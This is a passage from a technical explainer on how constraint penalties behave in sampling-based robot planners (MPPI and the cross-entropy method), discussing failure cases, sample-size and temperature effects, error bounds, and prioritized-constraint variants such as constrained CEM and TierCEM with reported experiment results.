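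In a comparison in *BC-MPPI* (2025), MPPI with only a penalty failed to reach its target in every scenario tested, and its collisions rose steeply with the number of obstacles. *BC-MPPI* attributes this to the planner neither filtering unsafe rollouts nor discounting them strongly, and concludes that penalties are insufficient for safety. But a weak discount comes from a low ρ/λ, so this explanation is a criticism of the settings more than of penalties themselves. Three other problems remain no matter how large ρ is.

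### When every sample breaks the rule

If the robot has skidded so close to the pillar that all 1,000 samples hit it, and each receives the same fixed penalty ρ, the guardrail has no effect and the planner follows the task cost alone. Every weight contains the factor exp(−ρ/λ), which cancels when MPPI divides by the total weight, just as Sₘᵢₙ does.

A graded penalty still separates bad samples from worse ones when every sample hits the obstacle. Suppose half the batch enters the pillar by 20 centimetres at one step and the other half by 60, and the deeper samples have 2 units less task cost. With λ = 1 and a fixed penalty of any size, the shallower half gets 12 per cent of the weight. A linear penalty of 10 per metre adds 4 units more to the deeper samples than to the shallower ones, so the shallower half gets 88 per cent. The averaged plan still hits the pillar, but less deeply, and the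 planner samples the next batch around that plan.

Adding a fixed penalty for each violating step falls between the two. It favours samples that leave the forbidden region sooner, but stops helping if all samples spend the same number of steps there.

Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of penalty in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*. Their planner samples 400 paths and estimates the probability of hitting a pedestrian at each step of each path. It adds a penalty proportional to that probability, plus a large fixed penalty wherever the probability exceeds 5 per cent. The fixed penalty almost eliminates risky samples, but they note that it must be high enough and the batch must contain at least a few low-risk samples. If the robot starts in a state that is already too risky, the proportional penalty and the number of steps that incur the fixed penalty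 still guide it out. They also make one sample in every batch a command to stand still, so that the planner can fall back on braking when the other samples fail.

In a simulated corridor six metres wide, the robot using the mixed penalty reached the end without a collision in 100, 98 and 98 per cent of runs with 4, 8 and 12 pedestrians. With standard MPPI, the figures were 86, 61 and 43 per cent. The gap cannot be attributed to the mixed penalty alone, because the standard version also planned around each pedestrian's average predicted path and ignored the uncertainty. A real robot had no collisions in a 65-second test among walking people. Its estimated collision probability averaged 2.3 per cent and peaked at 5.4 per cent, slightly above the limit set in the simulations.

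If every rollout collides, Palladino and colleagues' controller applies a rule outside the cost. It discards the new plan and commands the drone to hover at the last predicted state it had verified as safe.

### Averaging across an obstacle

Suppose every sample is safe, with half passing 60 centimetres to the left of the pillar and half 60 centimetres to the right. Their average goes through the centre of the pillar. No penalty weight can prevent this, because none of the samples incurs a penalty.

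Removing the samples that violate constraints doesn't help either. In *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization*, Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) simulated a car that moves at constant speed and steers between obstacles. They rejected infeasible samples and based each update on at least 1,024 feasible ones. Near an obstacle, the feasible samples split into a left group and a right group, and standard MPPI averaged them and kept steering toward the obstacle. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) identifies the same danger in a planner that makes every sample safe before averaging, so it also filters the final action.

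The usual reply is that the robot executes only the first action of the plan and then plans again, which tends to break the tie. A formula that Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab derive for the speed of convergence shows how this can happen. Suppose the current plan passes the pillar's centre a small distance d to the left. The updated plan passes it at a distance of about

d · (variance of the weighted samples) / (variance of the original samples).

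Penalising the samples in the middle shifts weight to those at the sides, so the variance usually rises and the lead grows. Suppose the samples' sideways positions at the pillar have a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, equal to the pillar's radius, and all samples have the same task cost. If the penalty effectively removes every sample that violates the guardrail, the ratio of the new variance to the old is about 2.5. A chance lead of 1 centimetre grows to about 2.5, 6, 16, 38 and then 72 centimetres over successive updates, so the plan clears the pillar after five updates. At ten updates a second, the robot travels a metre in that time.

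The tie can also persist. If the task cost strongly favours the shortest route, nearly all the weight falls on samples that just graze the left or right edge, 50 centimetres from the centre. If the original samples have a standard deviation of one metre, the ratio is a quarter, and each update pulls the plan back toward the middle. As the robot approaches, random actions have less time to move it sideways, so the samples spread less widely. Once their standard deviation falls to 40 centimetres, the ratio is about 1.6 and the plan moves to one side.

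This agrees with Trevisan and colleagues' defence, which relies on a 2005 paper by the physicist Hilbert Kappen. If the robot's actions really are noisy, driving toward the obstacle for a while and committing later is optimal, and Kappen proved that the symmetry breaks at some point. But the optimum balances the penalty against the task cost, so it can leave less room than the designer would like. Trevisan and colleagues say that they can reject risky samples but cannot guarantee that the resulting plan stays under the risk limit.

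The car simulation partly supports the reply. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab compared standard MPPI with a version that keeps two average plans, so that one can go left and the other right. With one update per action, standard MPPI rejected 56 per cent of its samples and the two-plan version rejected 51 per cent. With five updates per action, both rejected about 46 per cent, which would be expected if repeated updates break the tie before the car moves.

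Breaking the tie has a drawback, which another of their tests showed. Standard MPPI was set to pass an obstacle on the right when the obstacle grew and made the left side better. It stayed on the right because its samples no longer covered the left well enough to move the average there. The two-plan version switched to the left.

Palladino and colleagues simulate the averaged plan and check every state in it against the map before the drone executes anything, so they do not rely on the tie breaking in time. If the plan fails the check, the drone hovers, just as it does when every rollout collides. The check catches an average that runs into a mapped obstacle, but it does not produce a new route, so progress still depends on a later batch favouring one side.

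### When few samples are safe

A large penalty weight makes the plan depend only on the safe samples, which may be few. The usual measure of how many samples contribute to an average is the effective sample size, 1/Σwₖ², where the weights wₖ add up to one. It equals 1,000 if 1,000 samples have equal weights and 1 if a single sample has all the weight.

In the 1,000-sample example with λ = 1, the effective sample size is 1,000 at ρ = 2, 181 at ρ = 5 and 51 at ρ = 10. As ρ rises further, it approaches 50, the number of safe samples. The random error of an average is roughly the standard deviation of the samples divided by the square root of the effective sample size. If the sideways positions of the safe samples have a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, an average of 50 of them is typically off by about 7 centimetres. With only two safe samples, the error is about 35 centimetres, and the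 plan can jump from one step to the next.

Long horizons make safe samples rarer, because a rollout has to obey the rule at every step. If each step were safe with probability 0.9, independently of the others, about 42 of 1,000 rollouts would stay safe for 30 steps and about 2 would stay safe for 60. Real steps are not independent, since a path that is well clear at one moment is usually clear at the next, but the tendency is the same. *Laguerre-MPPI* (Tahori, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that arises even without constraints. Standard MPPI samples every action separately, so a longer horizon adds dimensions to the search and the same number of samples covers it more thinly. Laguerre-MPPI builds each action sequence from a fixed number of smooth curves, so the number of dimensions does not depend on the horizon.

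A designer can discount unsafe samples more heavily by raising the penalty ρ or lowering the temperature λ. Raising ρ leaves the safe samples' weights relative to one another unchanged, but lowering λ makes those weights more sensitive to differences in task cost. At λ = 0.1, a safe sample that costs one unit more than the best safe sample gets 0.000045 times its weight. The effective sample size can then fall far below the number of safe samples.

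If no sample is safe, however, raising the weight of a graded penalty has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With a linear penalty of 1,000 per metre and λ = 1, a sample that goes one centimetre deeper into the pillar than another gets 0.000045 times the other's weight. Almost all the weight falls on the least bad sample, so the plan is close to a single random draw. A fixed penalty avoids this because it adds the same amount to every sample's cost, but for the same reason it has no influence on the plan.

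*Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the temperature during planning according to how evenly the weights are spread. The planner cools quickly while many samples share the weight and more slowly once a few dominate. It was tested on tasks that require reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. With three obstacles and 3,000 rollouts, the effective sample size dropped from 91 per cent of the batch to below 0.1 per cent, or fewer than three samples, within four iterations. The planner still succeeded in all 100 trials, taking a median of 13 iterations, compared with 48 for a fixed cooling schedule. A small effective sample size is therefore harmless if the few samples that count are good and the planner can draw again around them.

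A narrow corridor was much harder. The adaptive planner succeeded in 22 of 100 trials and the fixed schedule in 16, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the temperature only redistributes weight among the samples, so it cannot help much when hardly any of them fit through the corridor.

### The error from a positive temperature

Even with infinitely many samples, MPPI's average differs from the best plan, because a positive temperature λ gives some weight to worse plans. For smooth, unconstrained problems, Homburger and colleagues prove that the error in the planned actions falls with the square of the sampling spread, and so in proportion to λ. The excess cost falls with the fourth power of the spread, and so in proportion to λ². It falls faster because a smooth cost is almost flat around its minimum, so a small error in the actions hardly raises it.

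But a fixed charge makes the cost jump at the boundary, and a linear penalty gives it a kink there, often exactly where the best plan lies. The one-variable problem of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1 shows what a kink does. With a linear penalty and ρ above 2, the minimum is at x = 1. The cost rises at a rate of 2 on the allowed side and ρ − 2 on the forbidden side. Averaging x with weights exp(−S/λ), where S is the penalised cost, gives, for small λ,

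x ≈ 1 − λ/2 + λ/(ρ − 2).

At a kink, the error is proportional to λ, as in the smooth case. But the cost is not flat there, so the excess cost is also proportional to λ rather than to λ². Halving the temperature λ therefore halves the excess cost instead of cutting it to a quarter.

The formula also shows which side of the limit the average falls on. With λ = 0.02, a weight of ρ = 12 puts it at about 0.99, just inside the limit, and ρ = 3 puts it at about 1.01, just outside. For ρ between 2 and 4, the penalty is exact, but MPPI still exceeds the limit slightly because the cost rises more gently on the forbidden side, which shifts the average in that direction. A ρ above 4 leaves a small, unintended safety margin of up to λ/2.

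Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, prove a bound that allows kinks. Let u* be the action sequence with the lowest penalised cost and u_λ the average that MPPI would return from infinitely many samples. Then

‖u_λ − u*‖ ≤ R + (D/p)·exp(−(γ − L·r)/λ).

Here D is the largest possible distance between two action sequences. R and r are distances from u*, with r smaller than R, and the person applying the bound can choose both. Every sequence farther than R from u* has a cost at least γ higher than that of u*. A random sample falls within r of u* with probability p. The Lipschitz constant L is the most the cost can change per unit change in the actions.

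The proof compares two groups of samples. Those within r of u* cost at most L·r more than the optimum, so their total weight is at least p·exp(−L·r/λ), on a scale where u* has weight 1. Those farther than R from u* have a total weight of at most exp(−γ/λ). The far samples' share of the total weight is therefore at most the second bound divided by the first. Each far sample can be off by at most D, and all other samples are off by at most R. As λ goes to zero, the exponential in this ratio also goes to zero, so R can be made arbitrarily small.

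One of the two assumptions that matter for guardrails is that L is finite. This excludes fixed penalties, because a tiny change in an action can carry the robot over the boundary and add the full penalty ρ. This seems to be mainly a limitation of the proof, though. The bound on the actions uses L only for samples close to u*, so the same argument works for a fixed penalty if p counts only the safe samples within r.

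Linear penalties satisfy the assumption, but their L grows with ρ, so r has to shrink to keep γ − L·r positive. In many dimensions, shrinking r reduces p sharply. For a sequence of 20 numbers, halving r makes p about a million times smaller, and the bound then requires a lower temperature.

The other assumption is that there is only one best plan. It fails when a robot can pass a pillar on either side at the same cost. Then γ is zero for any R smaller than the distance between the two routes, and the bound does not rule out an average that runs through the middle.

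### The error from a finite batch

The second bound from Lei and colleagues covers the difference between u_λ and the average that MPPI computes from M samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, this difference is at most

4·u_max·√(mN/(Mδ))·√(1 + χ²),

where u_max is the largest allowed value of any action component, m is the number of components per step and N is the number of steps. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the weighted distribution lies from the one that MPPI samples from. If w = exp(−S/λ) is a sample's weight before normalisation, then 1 + χ² is the average of w² divided by the square of the average of w. For a large batch, M/(1 + χ²) is the effective sample size.

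This bound requires only that the total cost lie between zero and some finite number C, so it covers a fixed penalty of any finite size. Lei and colleagues also give a simpler version, which replaces √(1 + χ²) with exp(C²/(2λ²)) but leads to the opposite conclusion about large penalties.

C must be at least the highest possible total cost, including the penalty. If the violators in the 1,000-sample example with ρ = 10 and λ = 1 have a task cost of 0 and the safe samples have a task cost of 2, then C = 10 and the simpler factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Doubling ρ raises it to e²⁰⁰. Taken at face value, this means that a strong guardrail requires an impossible number of samples.

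The chi-squared version shows that it doesn't. Suppose the task cost is the same for every sample, a fraction P(safe) of the samples obeys the rule, and the rest have their weight multiplied by d = exp(−ρ/λ). Then

1 + χ² = [P(safe) + (1 − P(safe))·d²] / [P(safe) + (1 − P(safe))·d]².

As ρ grows, d goes to zero and the expression levels off at 1/P(safe). If 5 per cent of samples are safe, the limit is 20, so the error bound approaches about 4.5 times its value without a guardrail. The effective sample size in the example is then 1,000/20 = 50, which is the number of safe samples. Once the charge is large enough to leave violating samples with almost no weight, raising it further hardly changes the error bound, which then depends on how few samples are safe.

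The simpler version is useless at real settings. For the drone of Palladino and colleagues, C is at least 50 and λ is 0.1, so the factor is at least e¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰, yet the drone flew around its obstacles with 500 rollouts. Lei and colleagues still use the simpler version in their guarantee for the whole control loop, which is that the system will reach a neighbourhood of its target with high probability if the horizon is long enough, the temperature low enough and the batch large enough. Because of the exponential factor, a large penalty makes the required batch size impractically large. The guarantee also gives no separate probability that the system obeys the constraints on the way to the target.

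Lei and colleagues tested their results on a simulated four-link arm, 73 centimetres long, that had to move through a narrow passage. The cost penalised approaching obstacles, self-collision and exceeding the joint limits. The planner looked five steps ahead, about four seconds, and chose four torques per step, or 20 in all, each limited to 0.10. With 5,000 samples and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.08 times √(1 + χ²). If only 5 per cent of samples were safe, it would be at least 0.36, while the longest torque sequence the limit allows has a length of 0.45. Even the tighter bound is therefore loose at this batch size.

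They ran the arm 200 times with samples centred on a nearly optimal plan and 200 times with samples centred on zero torque, using 5,000 samples and λ = 0.1. The distance between the arm's tip and its target shrank over 20 control steps and then stayed small. To separate the two kinds of error, they varied the temperature λ from 0.00001 to 100 and approximated an infinite batch by averaging 400,000 samples. Lower temperatures brought that average closer to the best plan but generally increased the error of a 5,000-sample batch. At the lowest temperatures, only a few of the 400,000 samples carry much weight, so the reference average is also uncertain.

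In the last test, they increased the batch from 500 to 50,000 samples. The error fell about tenfold, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, as the bound predicts. Samples centred on the nearly optimal plan gave smaller errors at every batch size. They ran this test at λ = 7, which is 70 times the temperature they used to control the arm. At that temperature, a penalty needs 70 times the weight to produce the same discount.

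## How a penalty acts inside the cross-entropy method

Unlike MPPI, CEM has no temperature and uses costs only to rank samples, so a guardrail penalty matters only if it changes which samples become elites. Multiplying every total cost by ten, or adding 500 to each, leaves the ranking unchanged. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) uses this invariance as the basis for a family of search methods, and *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) works out how CEM relates to that family. Multiplying only the task costs by ten can change the ranking, because it changes their size relative to the penalty.

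In the batch from the MPPI example, 950 of 1,000 samples break the rule, and each saves 2 units of task cost by doing so. If CEM keeps 50 elites, all of them break the rule when the fixed penalty ρ is 1.9, and all of them are safe when ρ is 2.1. Raising ρ further doesn't change the elites in this batch. In MPPI with λ = 1, even at ρ = 5, samples that break the rule still get almost half the weight.

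Costs in a real batch vary more. A safe sample i outranks a violating sample j if

ρ > (fᵢ − fⱼ)/vⱼ,

where f is the task cost. Once ρ exceeds the largest such ratio in the batch, every safe sample ranks above every violator. That ratio is always finite, because the batch is finite and every violator has v > 0. With a fixed penalty, v = 1 for every violator, so ρ only has to exceed the largest saving. A linear penalty can need much more. A plan that grazes the pillar by one millimetre and saves 1 unit of task cost requires ρ = 1,000 per metre, and larger batches tend to contain shallower grazes.

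### When there are more elites than safe samples

CEM keeps a fixed number of elites, no matter how few samples are safe. Suppose it keeps 50 of 1,000 samples, but only 20 are safe, and all 20 pass 60 centimetres to the left of the pillar's centre. Unsafe samples fill the other 30 places whatever the value of ρ, and the shape of the penalty determines which ones.

With a fixed penalty, the violators among the elites are those with the lowest task cost. If they pass through the centre of the pillar on average, the refitted mean passes 24 centimetres from the centre, well inside the pillar's 50-centimetre radius. With a linear penalty and a large ρ, the violators among the elites are those that enter the pillar least. If they pass 45 centimetres to the left of the centre, the refitted mean passes 51 centimetres from it and just clears the pillar. About half of the next batch will then be safe.

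In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Continuous Multi-extremal Optimization*, Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein compared the two penalty shapes on the ten-variable Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem, with limits on the sum of the variables. The fixed penalty gave worse results, which they attribute to batches where almost every sample broke a limit.

Their linear penalties had a weight of 1,000 in every experiment except the one that required the sum to be at most −15, where they used 2,000. They give no reason for the exception, but their results fit the multiplier rule for exact penalties. The lowest cost was 1,518 with a limit of −8, 2,677 with −10 and 7,489 with −15, so it rose by an average of 580 per unit between −8 and −10 and 962 per unit between −10 and −15. If the rate kept rising, the multiplier at −15 was above 1,000, and a weight of 1,000 would have left the penalised minimum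 outside the limit. The weight must exceed the multiplier even though CEM only ranks samples, because CEM searches for the minimum of whatever cost it ranks.

Kroese and colleagues also had to stop the Gaussian from narrowing too fast. On the unconstrained Rosenbrock function, their usual update settled at a value of about 7.5, although the minimum is 0. With a guardrail, if the Gaussian narrows while its elites still break the rule, later batches may contain no safe samples. A slower update fixed the problem, but the constrained runs took 4 to 27 seconds each, far longer than a robot can wait for its next action.

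*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) later used CEM with a fixed penalty to control robots from camera images, and handled the shortage of safe samples separately. The planner gave a large negative reward to any plan that broke a user's rule or ended outside a learned safe set. This set contained states from which the robot was likely to complete its task, based on earlier successes. If no plan in a batch ended in the safe set, the planner multiplied the required probability by 0.8 and restarted the search.

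### Elites on both sides of an obstacle

Even if every elite is safe, the refitted Gaussian can be centred on the obstacle. Suppose the samples' sideways positions as they reach a pillar are centred on it, with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, and the task cost favours the shortest route. About 320 of 1,000 samples miss the pillar. The elites are the 50 lowest-cost samples among these, and they pass within about 5 centimetres of the pillar's surface, roughly half on each side. The refitted Gaussian has a mean near the pillar's centre and a standard deviation of about 53 centimetres. A planner that executes the first action of the mean sequence heads straight for the pillar, and about two-thirds of the next batch hit it.

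Even after five refits, the plan usually still heads for the pillar. The spread cannot shrink much while the elites stay on both sides of the pillar, so the mean moves to one side only by chance. An uneven split among the 50 elites typically moves it by about 7 centimetres. By Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab's formula, such a shift grows in proportion to the change in variance. CEM resets its variance to that of the elites at each refit, so the variance hardly changes and a small shift barely grows.

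If one route has a clearly lower cost, the ranking is enough to choose it. Kroese and colleagues illustrate this with a function that has two peaks, of heights 1 and 0.8. CEM started nearer the lower peak, with a wide spread, and quickly converged on the higher one. When the two routes cost about the same, the planner can instead execute its best single sample, which it has already checked as a whole plan in the world model.

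### Constrained CEM

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed the penalty weight by changing how CEM chooses its elites. Their method samples policies, which are rules for choosing actions, instead of single action sequences. It works as follows:

1. Sample n policies from the current distribution.
2. Simulate each one and estimate its task performance and its constraint cost, which must not exceed a limit.
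3. Sort the policies by constraint cost and take the k lowest as elites.
4. If all k are within the limit, discard those elites, sort the feasible policies by task performance, and take the best k.
5. Move the distribution toward the elites, and repeat.

The method therefore selects elites without using task performance until at least k policies are feasible. Wen and Topcu point out that earlier planners that discarded violating samples are a special case, in which the constraint indicates only whether a sample broke the rule.

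With one constraint, steps 3 and 4 choose the same elites as ordinary CEM with a linear penalty and a large enough ρ. If fewer than k samples are feasible, both methods keep all of them and fill the remaining places with the samples that have the smallest violations. If at least k are feasible, both keep the k feasible samples with the best task performance. Constrained CEM doesn't require the programmer to choose ρ, but its elites are no safer. The two methods can still differ in the refit, where Wen and Topcu weight each elite by its task performance instead of equally.

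Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated robot with short-range sensors, a goal region and a region to avoid. Constrained CEM found feasible policies for all four combinations of objective and constraint they tried. In one, the robot had to reach the goal without entering the bad region in at least half of its runs. They also trained policies on that problem with a gradient-based method and a fixed penalty weight of 100. These policies either failed to meet the requirement or exceeded it by a wide margin, and constrained CEM outperformed every feasible policy from the gradient-based methods. The comparison changed both the optimiser and the treatment of the constraint, so it does not show that constrained CEM is better than CEM with a penalty.

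With several constraints, the method needs a way to compare violations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks samples by the number of constraints they break, then by total violation, then by reward. A plan that drives a metre into a person therefore ranks above one that crosses two lane markings by a centimetre each. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a single accumulated constraint cost, with an ensemble of world models to account for prediction errors.

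### Putting the rules in order

A designer may care more about one rule than another. In October 2026, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, introduced TierCEM, a version of CEM that takes an ordered list of rules and needs no weights. It measures how well a plan obeys each rule by the plan's worst step. In each round, it chooses elites as follows:

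1. Remove the plans that break the highest-priority rule, then those that break the next rule, and so on down the list.
2. If a rule would remove every remaining plan, keep them all and choose as elites those that break it least. Ignore the rules below it in this round.
3. If some plans pass every filter, choose as elites those that satisfy the lowest-priority rule by the widest margin.

After the last round, the planner executes actions from the best elite rather than the mean, which could run into an obstacle. Progress toward the goal can be one of the rules. On the learned world model, for example, a plan satisfies that rule if it ends closer to the goal than it started.

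TierCEM and constrained CEM also differ when few plans are safe. Constrained CEM takes the task into account only once there are enough feasible plans to fill the elite set. TierCEM, as published, keeps filtering as long as at least one plan survives, so it can refit its Gaussian to very few plans.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues compared TierCEM with constrained CEM and two weighted versions of ordinary CEM. One weighted version gives every constraint the same weight, and the other gives each constraint its own. Both weighted versions score a plan by adding a term for its final distance from the goal to its weighted average clearance from each forbidden region. They rescale every term within each batch to a common spread.

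These weighted scores reward a plan that is already safe for moving farther from the obstacle, so they are not guardrail penalties in the usual sense. Time spent far from an obstacle can also make up for a few steps inside it. The experiments therefore compare ways of measuring violations as well as ways of ranking plans.

### A lane blocked by a disk

In the simplest test, a point robot has to follow a lane to its goal, but a forbidden disk blocks the lane completely. To get past, the robot must either leave the lane or cross the disk. It controls its velocity directly, so it can also stop and obey both rules indefinitely. Each planner drew 1,200 samples a round, kept 24 elites, refitted ten times and looked eight steps ahead. The table shows how many runs out of 20 had each outcome.

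| Planner | Reached the goal | Entered the disk | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM: progress, then disk, then lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| TierCEM: progress, then lane, then disk | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Constrained CEM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared weight, 0.05 to 2 | 20 | 20 | 3 to 16 |
| Shared weight, 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight 0.5 for the disk, 0.02 for the lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Weight 0.02 for the disk, 0.5 for the lane | 20 | 20 | 0 |

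With a shared weight, the robot did not reach the goal without entering the disk at any tested value. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 2 also made the robot leave the lane more often, in 16 runs instead of 3. At a weight of 5, it usually stopped.

Separate weights of 0.5 and 0.02 matched TierCEM in both orders, though finding them took a search. When the disk had priority, the ratio mattered little. A disk weight of 0.5 kept the robot out of the disk in all 20 runs even with a lane weight of 0.35. But raising the lane weight to 0.5, which gives the shared-weight planner, put the robot in the disk in all 20. When the lane had priority, the robot left the lane in no runs at a ratio of 25 to 1, 6 runs at 5 to 1 and 15 runs at 2.5 to 1. The size of the weights also mattered. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the robot left the lane in no runs when the larger weight was 0.5 and in 5 runs when it was 5.

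TierCEM also needed tuning, though not of weights. In a search with five runs per setting, reducing the initial sample variance from 1 to 0.75 cut successful runs from five to two with the disk rule above the lane rule, and from five to none with the order reversed. Executing eight actions between plans instead of four restored all the successes, but the robot then entered the disk in four of the five runs with the disk rule above the lane rule.

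### Pushing a block

The next test was Push-T, in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block toward a target. The tool had to stay in a lane and out of a disk. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues first gave the planners the simulator's exact state, then replaced it with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts a pretrained vision network's image features. Small neural networks used those features to estimate the probability of breaking each rule, and another estimated the distance to the goal.

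The table gives the block's final distance from its target in pixels and the percentage of time steps in violation, each averaged over 20 runs.

| Planner | Exact: distance | Exact: disk | Exact: lane | Learned: distance | Learned: disk | Learned: lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM: progress, disk, lane | 21 | 0.5% | 65% | 58 | 10% | 66% |
| TierCEM: progress, lane, disk | 22 | 44% | 10% | 45 | 54% | 3% |
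| Constrained CEM | 21 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 105 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Shared weight, 0.5 | 17 | 20% | 15% | 22 | 35% | 20% |
| Disk 0.5, lane 0.02 | 15 | 1% | 72% | 46 | 12% | 79% |
| Disk 0.02, lane 0.5 | 18 | 30% | 12% | 15 | 47% | 26% |

With the exact state, constrained CEM was clearly the best planner. It brought the block as close to the target as TierCEM did and hardly ever broke a rule, whereas TierCEM spent 65 per cent of its steps outside the lane. There was a narrow route that satisfied both rules. TierCEM relaxes a rule whenever the current batch has no plan that satisfies it together with the higher-priority rules, even if a better search would find one.

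TierCEM finished closer to the target than constrained CEM when the target was farther away. As Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the target away in two stages, constrained CEM's final distance from it grew from 21 to 56 and then 88 pixels, while its violations stayed below 4 per cent. At the two farther positions, TierCEM, with the disk above the lane, finished 16 and 31 pixels away, but it was outside the lane for more than half of its steps.

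On the learned model, constrained CEM again obeyed the rules but left the block 105 pixels from its target. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues attribute this partly to a smaller batch of 300 samples, in which safe plans that completed the task were rare. TierCEM moved the block closer, but its disk violations rose from 0.5 to 10 per cent even when the disk had priority over the lane. Separate weights of 0.5 and 0.02 gave 12 per cent, but the runs varied too much to distinguish this from TierCEM's result. TierCEM did much better when the lane had priority, with 3 per cent lane violations against 26.

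Although TierCEM put progress first, it left blocks farther from the target than most of the weighted planners did. Any plan that ends closer to the goal satisfies the progress rule, however small the gain. TierCEM ranks the plans that satisfy it by the other rules, so it may rank a plan that moves the block one pixel closer above one that moves it fifty.

In another version of Push-T, the obstacle and the edge of the workspace did not conflict and, as expected, reversing the order of the rules made almost no difference. TierCEM broke the obstacle rule in 9.6 per cent of steps and the workspace rule in 20.9 per cent. Constrained CEM broke them in 8.7 and 20.4 per cent, and both methods finished 26 or 27 pixels from the target. Ordinary CEM with no constraints broke the rules in 12 and 41 per cent of steps, but finished about 15 pixels from the target. TierCEM can also run ordinary CEM for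 the first few rounds and apply its filters only in the remaining ones. More filtered rounds generally meant fewer violations and a larger final distance, so their number sets a trade-off much as a penalty weight does.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude from this task that weights do not carry over between tasks. Weights of 0.5 and 0.02 best protected the high-priority rule when the rules conflicted, but 0.5 and 0.1 did better here. The change mostly affected the lower-priority rule. Workspace violations fell from 35 per cent with the old weights to 29 per cent with the new ones, while obstacle violations stayed at about 10 per cent.

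In a separate test with a point robot, errors in the guardrail made TierCEM too cautious, while errors in the world model made it unsafe. When the clearance estimates were noisy, or came from a network trained on only half of the workspace, the robot stopped short of the goal. When the clearances were exact but the world model had the speed wrong by 80 per cent, the robot reached the goal and broke the rules in three of five runs.

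### Stalling

When the disk and lane rules both came before progress, TierCEM behaved like constrained CEM, and the point robot never reached the goal. Standing still broke neither rule, so neither filter ever removed every plan, and TierCEM never had to relax one. TierCEM succeeded in this test only when a designer had decided that the robot should break a safety rule rather than stop.

For the blocked lane, stopping was the correct result if both rules were absolute. But the robot also stopped when it didn't have to. In one variant, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the disk to the side so it no longer blocked the whole lane. TierCEM reached the goal in all ten runs without breaking a rule when progress ranked first, followed by the disk and then the lane, but in none when progress ranked last. They do not explain the difference, but it may arise because the gap is narrow. If the lane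 follows the diagonal, the disk leaves a gap about 0.2 units wide, while one action can move the robot by 1.2 units in each direction. Few random plans fit through, and when safety comes first, the filters remove the near misses that could guide the search toward the gap.

To stall, a robot must also be able to stop. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues repeated the blocked-lane test with a robot that had momentum, using only the disk rule and the lane rule, in that order. It reached the goal in at least 16 of 20 runs at every speed they tried, because no plan could keep it both in the lane and out of the disk. It left the lane and went around the disk when it had room to brake before reaching it, but went through the disk when its stopping distance was longer than the gap.

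The experiments do not include the priority order disk, progress, lane, which would suit a robot that must stay out of the disk but only prefers to stay in the lane. This order should let the robot leave the lane to make progress but never let it enter the disk. If the disk blocked every route, the robot would stop.

### Strict priority with finite weights

A penalty can reproduce a strict order if the costs are bounded and violations have a minimum size. Number the rules from 1, the most important, to N. Suppose the task costs of any two plans differ by at most C, and a plan that breaks rule n has a violation between δₙ and Vₙ. If two plans obey all the rules above n, the one that also obeys rule n always ranks higher when

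ρₙ·δₙ > C + Σₘ₍ₘ₎ ρₘ·Vₘ, summed over all rules m below n.

The left side is the smallest possible penalty for breaking rule n. The right side is the most a plan could gain by breaking it, through a lower task cost and by satisfying every less important rule.

With fixed penalties, δ and V are both 1, so if C = 10, three rules can have weights of 44, 22 and 11. Linear penalties need much larger weights. If violations range from one centimetre to one metre, the weights have to exceed about 10.2 million, 101,000 and 1,000. CEM can rank costs this large, but 32-bit arithmetic can't represent differences smaller than 1 when the total is ten million.

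If violations can be arbitrarily small, no finite linear weight ranks every safe plan above every unsafe one. Suppose one plan clips the pillar by a millimetre and has a task cost 1 unit lower than the only safe plan in the batch. With ρ = 100 per metre, its penalty is only 0.1, so it ranks above the safe plan. The penalty may still be exact, because a plan shifted one millimetre away from the pillar could be safe and have almost the same task cost. An ideal optimiser would find that plan, but a finite batch may not contain it.

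A designer can give the graded penalty a minimum size by adding a fixed amount for any violation. Let v be 0 for a safe plan and 1 plus the depth in metres for an unsafe one, with the depth capped at 1. For unsafe plans, v then lies between 1 and 2, and with C = 10, weights of 99, 33 and 11 are enough. Shallower violations still get smaller penalties when every sample breaks the rule.

The task cost must still be bounded. Because CEM uses only ranks, the programmer can replace a non-negative task cost f with f/(1 + f), which is always less than 1 and leaves the order of the safe plans unchanged. Penalty weights of 9, 3 and 1 then enforce the order of the three rules for any task. The same replacement would change the behaviour of MPPI, which weights plans according to the differences between their costs.

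## Choosing and adapting the penalty weight

Designers rarely know in advance how large ρ has to be, so many choose a large constant. Zang, Amine and colleagues (2026), in *SIT-LMPC*, list this among the typical ways to handle state constraints in MPPI and warn that it can make the controller too cautious. Other designers tune the weight in simulation before the robot runs, or let the controller change it as the robot moves.

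### Weights set by hand

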